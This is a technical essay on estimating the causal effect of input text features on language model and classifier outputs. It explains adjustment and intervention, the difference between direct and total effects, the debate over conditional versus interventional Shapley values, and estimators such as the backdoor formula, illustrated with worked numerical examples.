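# Estimating the Causal Effect of Inputs on Language Model Outputs: Adjustment and Experiment

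## Causal effects of text on a language model's output

A language model takes a text as input and assigns probabilities to the texts that could follow it. A feature of the input has a causal effect on the output if changing only that feature would change those probabilities. For example, a hospital considering a model to sort emergency patients will want to know whether the urgency rating would differ if the text described the same patient as a man instead of a woman. A developer who trains models against an automatic scorer will want to know whether long answers score highly because of their length or because the long answers in the sample happen to be better.

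Researchers estimate how a feature of a text affects a model's output in two ways. One is adjustment, in which they collect existing texts, some with the feature and some without, and compare the outputs for texts that are otherwise alike. The other is to intervene by changing the feature in a text and running the model again. Both methods belong to causal inference, the study of the effects of actions. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), an introduction to the field, causal conclusions always need assumptions beyond those that are enough to describe which things occur together.

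Much of the work that combines causal inference with text has a different aim from estimating how text affects a model's output. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2022 survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues, separates using text to study the world from using causal methods to study a model. Its example of the first is an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes than posts with a male one, and the question is whether the icon is the reason. The text of the posts helps answer this because it reveals their topic, which may be correlated with the icon and also affect likes. Its example of the second is a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) that takes in clinical notes from several hospitals and outputs a diagnosis. The question is whether the diagnosis would change if the note came from another hospital, in that hospital's style, about a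 patient in the same condition. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) further distinguishes studies that use text to correct for differences between cases from studies in which the treatment is part of the text. Studies of a language model's output are of the latter kind, with a model reading the text instead of a person.

### The model as a function

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) treats a language model with frozen weights (the numbers that training has set) as a fixed map from each prompt to a probability distribution over output texts. The same prompt always leads to the same distribution, but two runs may produce different texts because the program draws each text at random. A researcher can therefore use a number that describes the distribution as the outcome, such as the probability of the answer "yes", and either read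 it off directly or estimate it from repeated runs.

Nobody can observe how many likes the same people would have given the same post under both icons. Statisticians call this limit the fundamental problem of causal inference. A model, however, can process both versions of a text. Feder and colleagues point out in their survey that the predictor is itself the causal system, so it may be possible to compute the output that the other version would have produced.

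The counterfactual text, meaning the text as it would have been with one concept changed, is usually missing. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that nobody can produce a true one without knowing the whole process that generated the original. Nobody knows that process for texts that people wrote, so every counterfactual used in practice is an approximation, whether an editor writes it or a search through existing texts finds it.

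### Tokens and concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can be changed exactly. If we replace "he" with "she" at one position and run the model on both versions, the difference in the output is the effect of that replacement in that text. People seldom want to know that effect. For example, a hospital may ask about the effect of a patient's gender, which a note can express through a pronoun, a first name, a title or a mention of the patient's husband.

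*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) calls such higher-level units concepts, and its examples include sentiment, formality and topic. It also argues that a concept is more than the words that name it, because if a politician's name were deleted from an article about that politician, a classifier could probably still tell from the rest of the text who the article is about.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in models that rate the urgency of emergency patients, illustrates the difference with three edits. The main edit changes both the gender word and the first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs and medical history the same. A narrower edit changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", so the name still suggests a woman. The third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, a name from the same pool of Black female names. It changes tokens but not the concept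 of gender, so any effect on the rating is due to the wording.

The effects of wording can be large enough to distort estimates of other effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped all the gender terms in medical exam questions and, for comparison, paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence so that a similar share of the tokens changed. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the test did not detect a larger change in outputs from the gender swap than from the paraphrase. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed the outputs modestly more than the paraphrase did. Attributing all of the raw change after the swap to gender would therefore have overstated its effect.

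### The basic vocabulary

*CausaLM* gives the example of a classifier that takes in political commentary and outputs the probability that a piece is positive in sentiment. The *treatment*, T, is the feature whose effect we want to estimate, such as whether the piece contains positive adjectives (T = 1) or not (T = 0). The *outcome*, Y, is the measured property of the output, here the probability of positive sentiment. Each piece has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the probability the classifier would give if the piece had positive adjectives, and Y(0) is the probability if it had none. Running the classifier on the original piece gives one of these, but the other requires a version of the text that does not exist yet.

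The *average treatment effect* is the mean difference between the two across a stated population of texts:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

If positive adjectives would raise the mean probability from 0.5 to 0.7 over all the columns in a newspaper, the average treatment effect for those columns is 0.2. The expression *do(T = 1)* is Pearl's notation, in *Causal inference in statistics*, for setting the treatment to 1, as when an editor puts positive adjectives into every column, whatever the columnist wrote. Conditioning, E[Y | T = 1], selects the columns whose writers chose to use positive adjectives. Those columns are likely to differ from the rest in other ways too, and then E[Y | T = 1] differs from E[Y | *do(T = 1)*].

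A causal claim needs to state the population of prompts used for comparison, because the effect can depend on it. Park and Zhou consider a prompt that asks for writing in a politically progressive tone. This prompt has almost no effect on the probability of a conservative text compared with the average over all prompts, since hardly any of the texts that people request are political, but it greatly lowers that probability compared with the average over prompts that ask for political writing.

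A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows state which variables may affect which directly. For the commentary example, arrows run from the political figure under discussion to the adjectives, from both of these to the text, and from the text to the classifier's output. The arrows that are absent carry the stronger claims, since a missing arrow rules a direct effect out, while an arrow only allows for one. A *structural causal model* adds an equation and a noise term for each variable. *CausaLM* writes the equations for a document in two steps, to which the model under study adds a third:

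(C₀, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

X = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε_X)

Y = f(X)

The C's are the concepts, X is the text and f is the model under study. The noise terms ε stand for everything else that went into the document. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and determines the truth, or the probability, of counterfactual claims. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built complete models of this kind, including one for job applicants' CVs. They chose the equations for the concepts and had a language model write each CV, with a template and an invented author persona as part of the noise. To get the CV of the same applicant with a different race, they changed that one concept, kept all the noise fixed, recomputed whatever depends on race and had the language model write the CV again. The resulting counterfactual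 text is exact, which is rare, but the texts are synthetic.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If the treatment is a columnist's choice of adjectives and the outcome is a classifier's output, the politician under discussion is a confounder, because the politician influences which adjectives the columnist chooses and also affects the output in other ways, such as through the name itself. A *mediator* is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. If the question were about the effect of the politician, the adjectives would be a mediator, because columnists choose them with the politician in mind and they in turn affect the output. A variable's role therefore depends on which effect is being studied.

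A *collider* is a common effect of treatment and outcome. Suppose users post a chat online only when the prompt or the answer is odd. Posting is then a collider. In a study of posted chats, every ordinary prompt would have an odd answer, so ordinary prompts would seem to cause odd answers even if the oddness of the prompt had no effect. According to Gat and colleagues, someone editing a text should hold confounders fixed but not colliders, and should let mediators change with the treatment unless only its direct effect is of interest.

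### Where confounding comes from

A reader may object that a language model leaves no room for confounding. Income can confound a study of a drug's effect on health because it also affects health in ways that don't involve the drug. But a language model's output depends only on the input text, the frozen weights and the random draw, so it is unclear what could be a confounder.

The objection is correct when the treatment is the whole text, because the effect of replacing one complete text with another is simply the difference between two runs. But here the treatment is one concept in the text, and the other concepts in the text can also change the output. People do not choose these concepts independently when they write. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, show this in a graph where a writer has in mind one property, such as politeness,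 and other properties that may be correlated with it, such as topic, and all of them affect the text. Comparing polite emails with rude ones therefore also means comparing the different topics people are polite and rude about.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the case of a reward model, a model that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Suppose that negative texts in the sample contain more typos than positive ones. A comparison of average scores can then show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model whose scores do not depend on sentiment at all. Invented numbers make this concrete. Let a reward model give 1 to any clean review and 0 to any review with typos, and let the sample contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews:

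| | Clean (score 1) | With typos (score 0) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Negative reviews | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |

The difference in means is 0.5, but sentiment has no effect on the score. Strictly speaking, the confounder is whatever makes sentiment and typos occur together, perhaps an angry customer's haste. It affects the score through the typos, which is why many authors call the typos themselves a confounding factor.

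Reber and colleagues deliberately produced the same error with real reward models and classifiers. They added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on a reward model's score, but the plain difference in mean scores suggested that it lowers the score, and the apparent harm grew with the share of misspelt words. In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. They kept the number of reviews at 9,374 and changed only the mix, so that long reviews were increasingly often positive. The estimate from the plain comparison changed with the mix, and since the classifier stayed the same, the change can only have come from the collection of reviews.

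In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) also found significant bias in naive estimates, which they attribute to the same words carrying both the treatment and the other relevant features. Holding the entire text constant doesn't solve this problem. Gui and Veitch observe that the text determines whether an email is polite, so identical emails can't differ in politeness. Researchers therefore have to specify which features of the text to hold constant.

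### Adjustment and intervention

Adjustment holds those features constant by comparing texts that share them. In the table above, positive and negative reviews have the same mean score among the clean texts, and again among the texts with typos, so the difference averaged over the two groups is zero, which is the correct effect. Pearl's backdoor criterion is a rule for determining from a causal graph which variables are sufficient to adjust for. Matching is a form of adjustment that pairs each text with a similar one that differs in the treatment. It requires no new texts, and Gat and colleagues report that their matching method is up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model generate the missing texts. But adjustment corrects only for features that someone thought of and measured. If the angry customers also wrote shorter reviews, and length affected the score, comparing reviews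 within the typo groups would not remove that bias.

Intervention breaks the link between concepts because an editor, rather than the original writer, sets the value of the treatment. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews in this way, producing a dataset of 15,089 texts. Their toy example starts with a review that has four stars out of five: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". An editor changes the lobster to terrible but keeps the excellent decor and rude waiter, and the rating falls to two. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions estimates the effect of food quality for that review, without requiring a list of every other feature that tends to go with good food. However, the estimate is only as good as the edit, and both human and machine editors often change more than they meant to.

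### Prompt, training data and reasoning

How easily a researcher can intervene depends on the input. The prompt is the easiest to change, because the weights stay frozen and testing an edited prompt takes one more run of the model.

Training data is also text, but it affects the output through the model's weights. The treatment might be how often a fact occurs in the training data, and the outcome the probability that the trained model states the fact correctly. Intervening directly on that frequency requires training another model on altered data, which for a large model can be too expensive to justify for one question. Comparing facts that already occur often with facts that occur rarely is cheaper, but it is subject to all the confounding described above.

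The remaining kind of input is text that the model has itself produced. Many models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input from which the answer follows. For a prompt x, reasoning r and answer y, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The reasoning mediates the prompt's effect on the answer. If the reasoning is the treatment, the prompt is a confounder, because it influences both the reasoning and the answer. Hard questions tend to lead to longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so without adjustment, longer reasoning could be correlated with more mistakes even if it prevented some.

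## Deciding which effect to estimate

"The effect of gender on a CV's score" can refer to several quantities, depending on whether other parts of the CV change along with the gender and which CVs the researchers average over. Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. Researchers have to choose the estimand before they choose between adjustment and intervention, because either method can produce an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

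### Total and direct effects

Suppose an employer uses a model to score CVs, and gender affects the applicants' education and work experience. If an editor changes the stated gender on a CV from male to female but leaves the degree and jobs alone, the change in the score is the *direct effect* of gender, which does not pass through education or experience. If the editor also changes the degree and jobs to what the same applicant would have had as a woman, the change is the *total effect*, which includes the effect through these mediators.

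Let Y(t, m) be the score when gender is t and the mediators have the values m, and let M(t) be the values that the mediators would take under gender t. Then:

Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

For example, suppose a model gives applicants 10 points for each year of experience and subtracts 5 points if the applicant is a woman. Suppose also that being a woman reduces experience by two years on average. The direct effect is −5 and the total effect is −25. If the developer removed the 5-point penalty, the direct effect would be zero, but the total effect would still be −20. If the penalty applied only to applicants with less than five years of experience, the direct effect would depend on m, the number of years at which experience is held fixed, so anyone reporting it would have to specify m.

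A developer needs the direct effect to find out whether the model reacts to the word "woman", but the total effect to find out how much lower women score because of everything their gender has led to.

In the synthetic CV data of Toker and colleagues, gender affects an applicant's quality label (such as "weak" or "outstanding") only through mediators such as education and experience. Its direct effect on the label is therefore zero, but its total effect is 0.369, measured as the sum of the absolute changes across the labels. Switching the gender and regenerating the CV changed GPT-4o's output by 0.208 on the same measure. The new CVs can differ in education and experience as well as in stated gender, so we can't tell from this figure whether the stated gender itself affected the output.

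One line in an editor's instructions can determine which effect is estimated. Toker and colleagues had a language model edit texts, and in one prompt they instructed it to keep every other concept fixed, which targets the direct effect. In another, they instructed it to keep only the confounders fixed and named the mediators without fixing them, which targets the total effect. CEBaB's editors kept the other aspects of a review fixed, so CEBaB measures a direct effect, unlike LIBERTy.

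### Treated, untreated and all cases

An effect can also differ between the texts that already have the feature and those that lack it. Reber and colleagues define three averages for this reason:

Effect on the treated: ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Effect on the untreated: ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 0]

Effect on all cases: ATE = P(T = 1) · ATT + P(T = 0) · ATU

Let the treatment be length and the outcome a reward model's score. The ATT compares the long answers with shortened versions of themselves, and the ATU compares the short answers with lengthened versions. Suppose 80% of the answers are long because their questions are complicated, and shortening them would lower their scores by 2 points each. The other 20% answer simple questions, and lengthening them would lower their scores by 1 point each. The ATT is then +2, the ATU is −1 and the ATE is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. A developer who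 looked only at the ATE and lengthened the short answers would lower their scores. In a sample with equal numbers of long and short answers, the ATE would be 0.5, even with the same reward model, ATT and ATU.

Reber and colleagues report that the three quantities can differ substantially for real reward models, and see no reason to expect them to match. The treatment may also need a narrower definition, since there is more than one way to make an answer longer.

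### Individual effects that cancel

An *individual effect* is the change in the output for one text. The average treatment effect can be zero even if every individual effect is as large as possible. Suppose a model reads two features, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1 equally often and independently of the other. The model answers 1 exactly when they agree:

| B | Answer if A = 0 | Answer if A = 1 | Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 |
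|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

B is 0 in half the texts, so the average effect of A is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+1) = 0. By symmetry, the average effect of B is also zero. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model uses neither feature, although switching either one flips every answer. This average also depends on the population. If B were 1 in 80% of the texts, the average effect of A would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

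Something similar happens with real prompts. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 198 difficult science questions, asking each one 100 times with a polite opening ("Please answer the following question") and 100 times with a commanding one ("I order you to answer the following question"). The share of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, there was no significant difference between the two openings for this model. Because these two gaps are the largest among 198 questions, they probably overstate the true differences, but with 100 runs per prompt, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 60 points.

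To keep effects from cancelling, a researcher can average their absolute size, E|Y(1) − Y(0)|. For the model in the table, this average is 1. If the outcome is a yes-or-no answer, it is the share of texts for which the answer changes. This average discards the direction of the effect, and random sampling can inflate it. A model that outputs "yes" half the time under both prompts will give different answers in half of all pairs of single runs, although the prompt has no effect. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" avoids this inflation.

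The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. To rank concepts by importance, Toker and colleagues average the effects over texts and then take absolute values, so opposite effects can still cancel. To measure a model's sensitivity, they take the absolute value for each text before averaging, which produced the 0.208 above. The model in the table would score zero on the first measure and the maximum on the second.

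### Dividing effects in arithmetic and logic

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes total from direct effects in arithmetic word problems. In one example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model has to give the new total. The numbers should affect the model's answer through the correct result, 25, but they may also affect it directly, for instance because a certain number was frequent in the training data. The wording affects the correct result only through the operation it calls for, here addition. Stolfo and colleagues call the rest of the wording the surface form.

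To measure the total effect of the numbers, they replaced the originals with numbers that give a different result. For the direct effect, they chose new numbers that give the same result, such as 10 and 15. They did the same for the wording, swapping in a problem with either a different operation or the same one. One of their outcomes was whether the model's most probable answer changed, so effects in opposite directions could not cancel out. An ideal model would always change its answer when the correct result changes and never when it stays the same.

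Most of the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) were far from this ideal. They changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. For GPT-3 Davinci-003, which was instruction-tuned, the total and direct effects of the numbers differed by 84% on problems with two numbers. But on problems with three numbers, its direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87, so it changed its answer 87% of the time when it should have kept it.

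Stolfo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the operation, because turning an addition problem into a subtraction problem meant using a different text, which also changed the surface form. They write that the ideal solution would be careful human editing that changes the text as little as possible. Instead, they compared the total effect of the wording with the direct effect of the surface form to gauge the operation's contribution. The difference between the two is only a rough guide, because if the new surface form alone would have changed an answer, changing the operation as well cannot add to the count of changed answers.

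*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) applies the same scheme to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar". Without the negation, the inference runs the other way, so "I have sugar" follows from "I have brown sugar". The correct label therefore depends on which of the two words is more general and on the context's monotonicity, meaning whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference. When one word is more general than the other, the second sentence follows exactly when these two features match. A perfect model for this task would behave like the model in the table above.

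This is a problem for the study's original definition of the total effect, which was the mean prediction after a change minus the mean prediction before it. In a balanced sample, a perfect model would switch from "follows" to "does not follow" as often as the reverse, and its total effect would be zero. The later version, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, defines each effect as the share of cases in which the prediction changes. The results for changes to the word pair are the same in both versions, so only the definition needed correcting:

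| Model | Predictions changed when the label changes (total) | Predictions changed when the label stays the same (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.350 | 0.341 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | 0.613 | 0.343 |
| The same, with further training on HELP | 0.754 | 0.276 |
| InfoBERT | 0.674 | 0.291 |

SNLI and MNLI are large general datasets for the task, and HELP is a small one built for this kind of logic. BERT was about as likely to change its prediction when it should not as when it should. When the context changed instead of the word pair, the models trained only on the large datasets mostly did not change their predictions when they should have. These models included the MNLI-trained RoBERTa, which scores 94% on MNLI.

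For this model, the direct effect of the context was larger than the total effect. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, since they drew the two sets of changes independently. But the definitions allow this result even without sampling error. The total effect covers only changes that alter the correct label, and the direct effect covers only changes that preserve it, so the direct effect is not part of the total effect.

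Rozanova and colleagues were most interested in the effect of monotonicity and word relation on the model's output through the correct label, but they had no feasible way to isolate it. They also did not measure the effects that bypass the correct label. For example, a model might answer "follows" whenever the first word is more specific than the second, whatever the context. They suspect that the MNLI-trained RoBERTa does this.

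### The dispute over Shapley values

A similar choice divides researchers who use Shapley values, a popular way of crediting a prediction to the features of the input. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

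Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. A model needs a complete input, however, so a researcher has to fill in the absent features. There are two common ways to do this:

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws the absent features from cases that share the known ones, while the interventional version draws them from all cases. For example, if a medical record is known to include a pregnancy, the conditional version will fill in the patient's sex as female, but the interventional version will sometimes fill in male.

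Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. In their main example, two binary features are always equal, and a function returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average. With conditional filling, the second feature's value determines the value filled in for the first. Adding the second feature before the first raises the expected output by ½, and adding it after the first changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore ¼, half of the total credit, even though the function ignores it. With interventional filling, the second feature gets zero and the first gets the full ½.

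Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the values that a program receives. The features may affect one another, but someone running the program can set one input without changing the rest. The interventional formula therefore equals E[Y | *do(X_S = x_S)*], and deriving it requires no causal graph of the world. The designers of SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, had proposed the conditional formula and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional formula correct and the proposal to use the conditional one mistaken.

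In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional version. They object that interventional filling combines values into inputs that never occur in the data, and that a model can behave very wrongly on such inputs because it wasn't trained on them. They tested this with an outlier detector on synthetic data with 20 features, where the outliers differed from the other cases in how the first five features related to the rest. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the largest Shapley values. The detector was 100% accurate, but the interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

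Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional Shapley value of sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both. An auditor who relied on the interventional value could approve a model that treats people almost exactly as the first one did.

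Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is the right answer if the second network no longer responds to the sex field and infers the same information from other fields. The outlier test is harder for them to rebut, because the model's output on impossible inputs distorts the explanation of its output on real inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy" and calculates both. The conditional version is unsuitable for estimating what would happen to the output if someone changed a feature of the input, because it also credits the feature with the information it carries about other features. The interventional version estimates the effect of changing a feature while leaving the others alone, so it corresponds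 to a direct effect.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that measures total effects and can split them into direct and indirect parts. It fills in the absent features with the values they would take if someone set the known features in the world. In the CV example, setting gender would change education and experience, but setting education would not change gender. To use this method, the researcher has to know or assume which features affect which.

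## Estimating an effect from existing data by adjustment

Suppose a company logs the questions people ask its model and whether each answer was correct. It wants to know whether polite wording makes a correct answer more likely. The estimand is the total effect of politeness on correctness, averaged over all the logged questions. The logs contain both polite and impolite questions, but no question appears in both forms, so the company has to compare different questions.

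### Choosing what to adjust for

The analyst starts by listing every variable that might affect politeness or correctness, including any that the logs do not record, and then draws a causal graph. In a simple version, hard questions make people curt, so an arrow runs from difficulty to politeness. Both of these affect the text, and the text affects the answer:

politeness → text → answer

politeness ← difficulty → text → answer

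The upper path carries the effect the company wants to measure. The lower path causes the confounding. It is a *backdoor path*, a path from the treatment to the outcome whose first arrow points into the treatment.

The next step is to find a set of variables, Z, that satisfies Pearl's *backdoor criterion*:

1. Z contains no descendant of the treatment, meaning no variable that the treatment affects, whether directly or through other variables.
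2. Z blocks every backdoor path from the treatment to the outcome.

A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it, as with C in A → C ← B. Z blocks a path if it contains any variable that is not a collider on that path. A path with a collider is already blocked, as long as Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

In the graph above, difficulty alone satisfies the criterion. The text lies on the backdoor path but does not satisfy the criterion, because politeness affects it. Answer length is also unsuitable because politeness affects it. If length is a mediator, adjusting for it would remove part of the total effect.

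When Z satisfies the criterion, the backdoor formula gives the effect of setting the treatment T to a value t:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

In words, we take the cases with T = t, find how the outcome is distributed in each group z, and average over the groups according to their share of the whole population. Feder and colleagues derive the version for means as follows:

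E[Y(t)] = Σ_z E[Y(t) | Z = z] · P(Z = z) (splitting the mean by group)

= Σ_z E[Y(t) | T = t, Z = z] · P(Z = z) (conditional ignorability)

= Σ_z E[Y | T = t, Z = z] · P(Z = z) (consistency and overlap)

Conditional ignorability means that, within a group, whether a question is polite is independent of how the model would do on it under either wording. If the graph is right, the backdoor criterion guarantees this. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a polite question is the outcome it would have had if someone had made its wording polite. This can fail if the logs treat several kinds of politeness with different effects as one. Overlap is necessary because a group without polite questions has no mean outcome for polite questions to put into the formula.

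### A worked example

Let the logs contain 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Polite | Not polite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 questions, 90% correct | 100 questions, 88% correct |
| Hard | 100 questions, 52% correct | 400 questions, 50% correct |
| All | 500 questions, 82.4% correct | 500 questions, 57.6% correct |

The model answered 360 + 52 = 412 of the polite questions correctly and 88 + 200 = 288 of the others, so the raw gap is 24.8 percentage points. But among easy questions the gap is only 2 points, and among hard ones it is also 2 points. The backdoor formula weights each group by its share of all questions, which is one half:

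Polite: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 52 = 71%

Not polite: 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 50 = 69%

The adjusted effect is therefore 2 points. The raw comparison weights the same four accuracies differently, because 80% of the polite questions are easy and only 20% of the impolite ones are. Among impolite questions, the model scores 38 points higher on easy ones than on hard ones, so the difference in mix adds (0.8 − 0.2) × 38 = 22.8 points to the true effect of 2.

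Adjusting for difficulty would not be enough in every graph. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example in which adjusting for one variable blocks one backdoor path and opens another. The same could happen here if a user's occupation affected both politeness and the difficulty of the questions, while the subject of a question affected both its difficulty and how much the model knows about it:

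politeness ← occupation → difficulty ← subject → answer

Difficulty is a collider on this path, so the path creates no bias unless the analyst adjusts for difficulty. Among hard questions, those from people whose work rarely leads to hard questions are more likely to be on a hard subject. Politeness is then correlated with subject among these questions, and subject affects the answer. The analyst still needs difficulty in Z to block the original backdoor path, but adding either occupation or subject to Z blocks this one too.

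### Five ways to compute the estimate

A log has no column for difficulty, topic or tone, so the analyst has to derive them from the text. Feder and colleagues describe two families of methods for doing this. One compresses each text into a few numbers, for example with a topic model, which represents a document as a mixture of topics. The other trains a language model to predict the treatment and the outcome from the text, then adjusts for the internal representation the model learns. Errors in either kind of measurement leave some confounding.

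*Stratification* is the calculation in the worked example. It assumes nothing about how difficulty affects accuracy, and anyone can check it by hand. It works well for one or two labels, but ten yes-or-no properties of a text define 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of questions in the example.

*Regression* replaces the table with a function g(t, z) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the confounders. The analyst predicts the outcome of every question twice, with politeness set to 1 and to 0, and averages the differences. For the example, the fitted function is

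accuracy = 50 + 2 × polite + 38 × easy

which reproduces all four cells. Regression can handle dozens of confounders, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content), because it pools information from similar texts. But the answer depends on the form chosen for g. The function above assumes that politeness has the same effect on easy and hard questions, which happens to be true here. A regression will also return a prediction for polite questions about tax law if the logs contain none, without any sign that it is extrapolating.

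The confounder may also be a whole document, and then nobody can sum over all its possible values. Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, train a language model on sequences that place the confounder before the treatment and the treatment before the outcome. They then draw a sample of S confounders, append the chosen treatment to each one and average the predicted probabilities of the outcome:

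P(y | do(t)) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | t, zₛ)

One of their applications concerns whether the presence of a theorem affects a paper's chances of acceptance.

With *matching*, the average difference within pairs estimates the effect on the treated, provided that every polite question is paired with a similar impolite one. With text, a person can read the pairs and judge whether the paired questions are alike. The pairing usually relies on a distance between word counts or embeddings, and two questions with similar embeddings may still differ in difficulty. Similar impolite questions can also be scarce. In the example, 400 polite easy questions are matched to only 100 impolite ones, so each impolite question counts four times and the estimate becomes noisier.

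*Inverse-probability weighting* uses a model of the treatment instead of a model of the outcome. The *propensity score* e(z) is the probability that a question with confounders z is polite. Each polite question gets the weight 1/e(z), and each impolite one gets 1/(1 − e(z)). In the example, e is 0.8 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones. The 400 polite easy questions get a weight of 1.25 each and the 100 polite hard ones get a weight of 5 each, so each group has a total weight of 500. The impolite easy and hard groups also have total weights of 500 each. The weighted means are 71% for polite questions and 69% for impolite ones.

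A classifier can estimate e(z) from text, and the resulting weights can be used for any outcome. But if the text includes words that reveal the treatment, such as "please", the classifier will return a probability close to 1. An impolite question with a probability of 0.99 would get a weight of 100, and a few such questions can dominate the estimate.

*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct its errors. The most common version is:

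Effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ g(1, zᵢ) − g(0, zᵢ) + tᵢ(yᵢ − g(1, zᵢ)) / e(zᵢ) − (1 − tᵢ)(yᵢ − g(0, zᵢ)) / (1 − e(zᵢ)) ]

In large samples, this gives the right answer if either g or e is correct. Suppose g ignores difficulty and predicts 82.4% for every polite question and 57.6% for every impolite one. On its own, g would give the raw gap of 24.8 points. With the correct weights, g's errors average −11.4 points for polite questions and +11.4 for impolite ones. Adding these averages to the predictions gives means of 71% and 69%.

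This property is useful with text because analysts typically learn both functions with large models, and neither will be exact. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so two moderately accurate models may be enough. Fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another helps, since a model that had memorised its training texts would have almost no errors on them to correct.

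### Partial dependence plots

Many people who train predictive models already compute the backdoor formula without calling it that. A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. The program sets that input to the same value in every case, leaves the other inputs as they are and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values:

PD(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(t, zᵢ)

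Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the backdoor formula, where z is all the other inputs. Applying it to the regression for the polite questions gives 71% for t = 1 and 69% for t = 0. The interventional version of Shapley values uses the same average.

The plot shows the effect of the input on the real outcome only if g predicts that outcome well and the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion. Neither is guaranteed. When Zhao and Hastie trained three algorithms on data about 398 car models, the plots differed in whether they showed fuel economy rising or falling with acceleration time. The other inputs may violate the criterion because developers usually choose inputs that improve prediction, and descendants of the treatment, which the criterion excludes, are often good predictors.

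Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices tend to be higher in areas further from the city's employment centres. But when a random forest (an average of many decision trees) is trained on these data and the other attributes are held fixed, the predicted price falls with distance, mainly in areas very close to the city. One of those attributes, the crime rate, may depend on how central an area is. Zhao and Hastie therefore interpret the unadjusted trend as the total effect of distance, and the model's predictions with the other attributes fixed as showing its direct effect.

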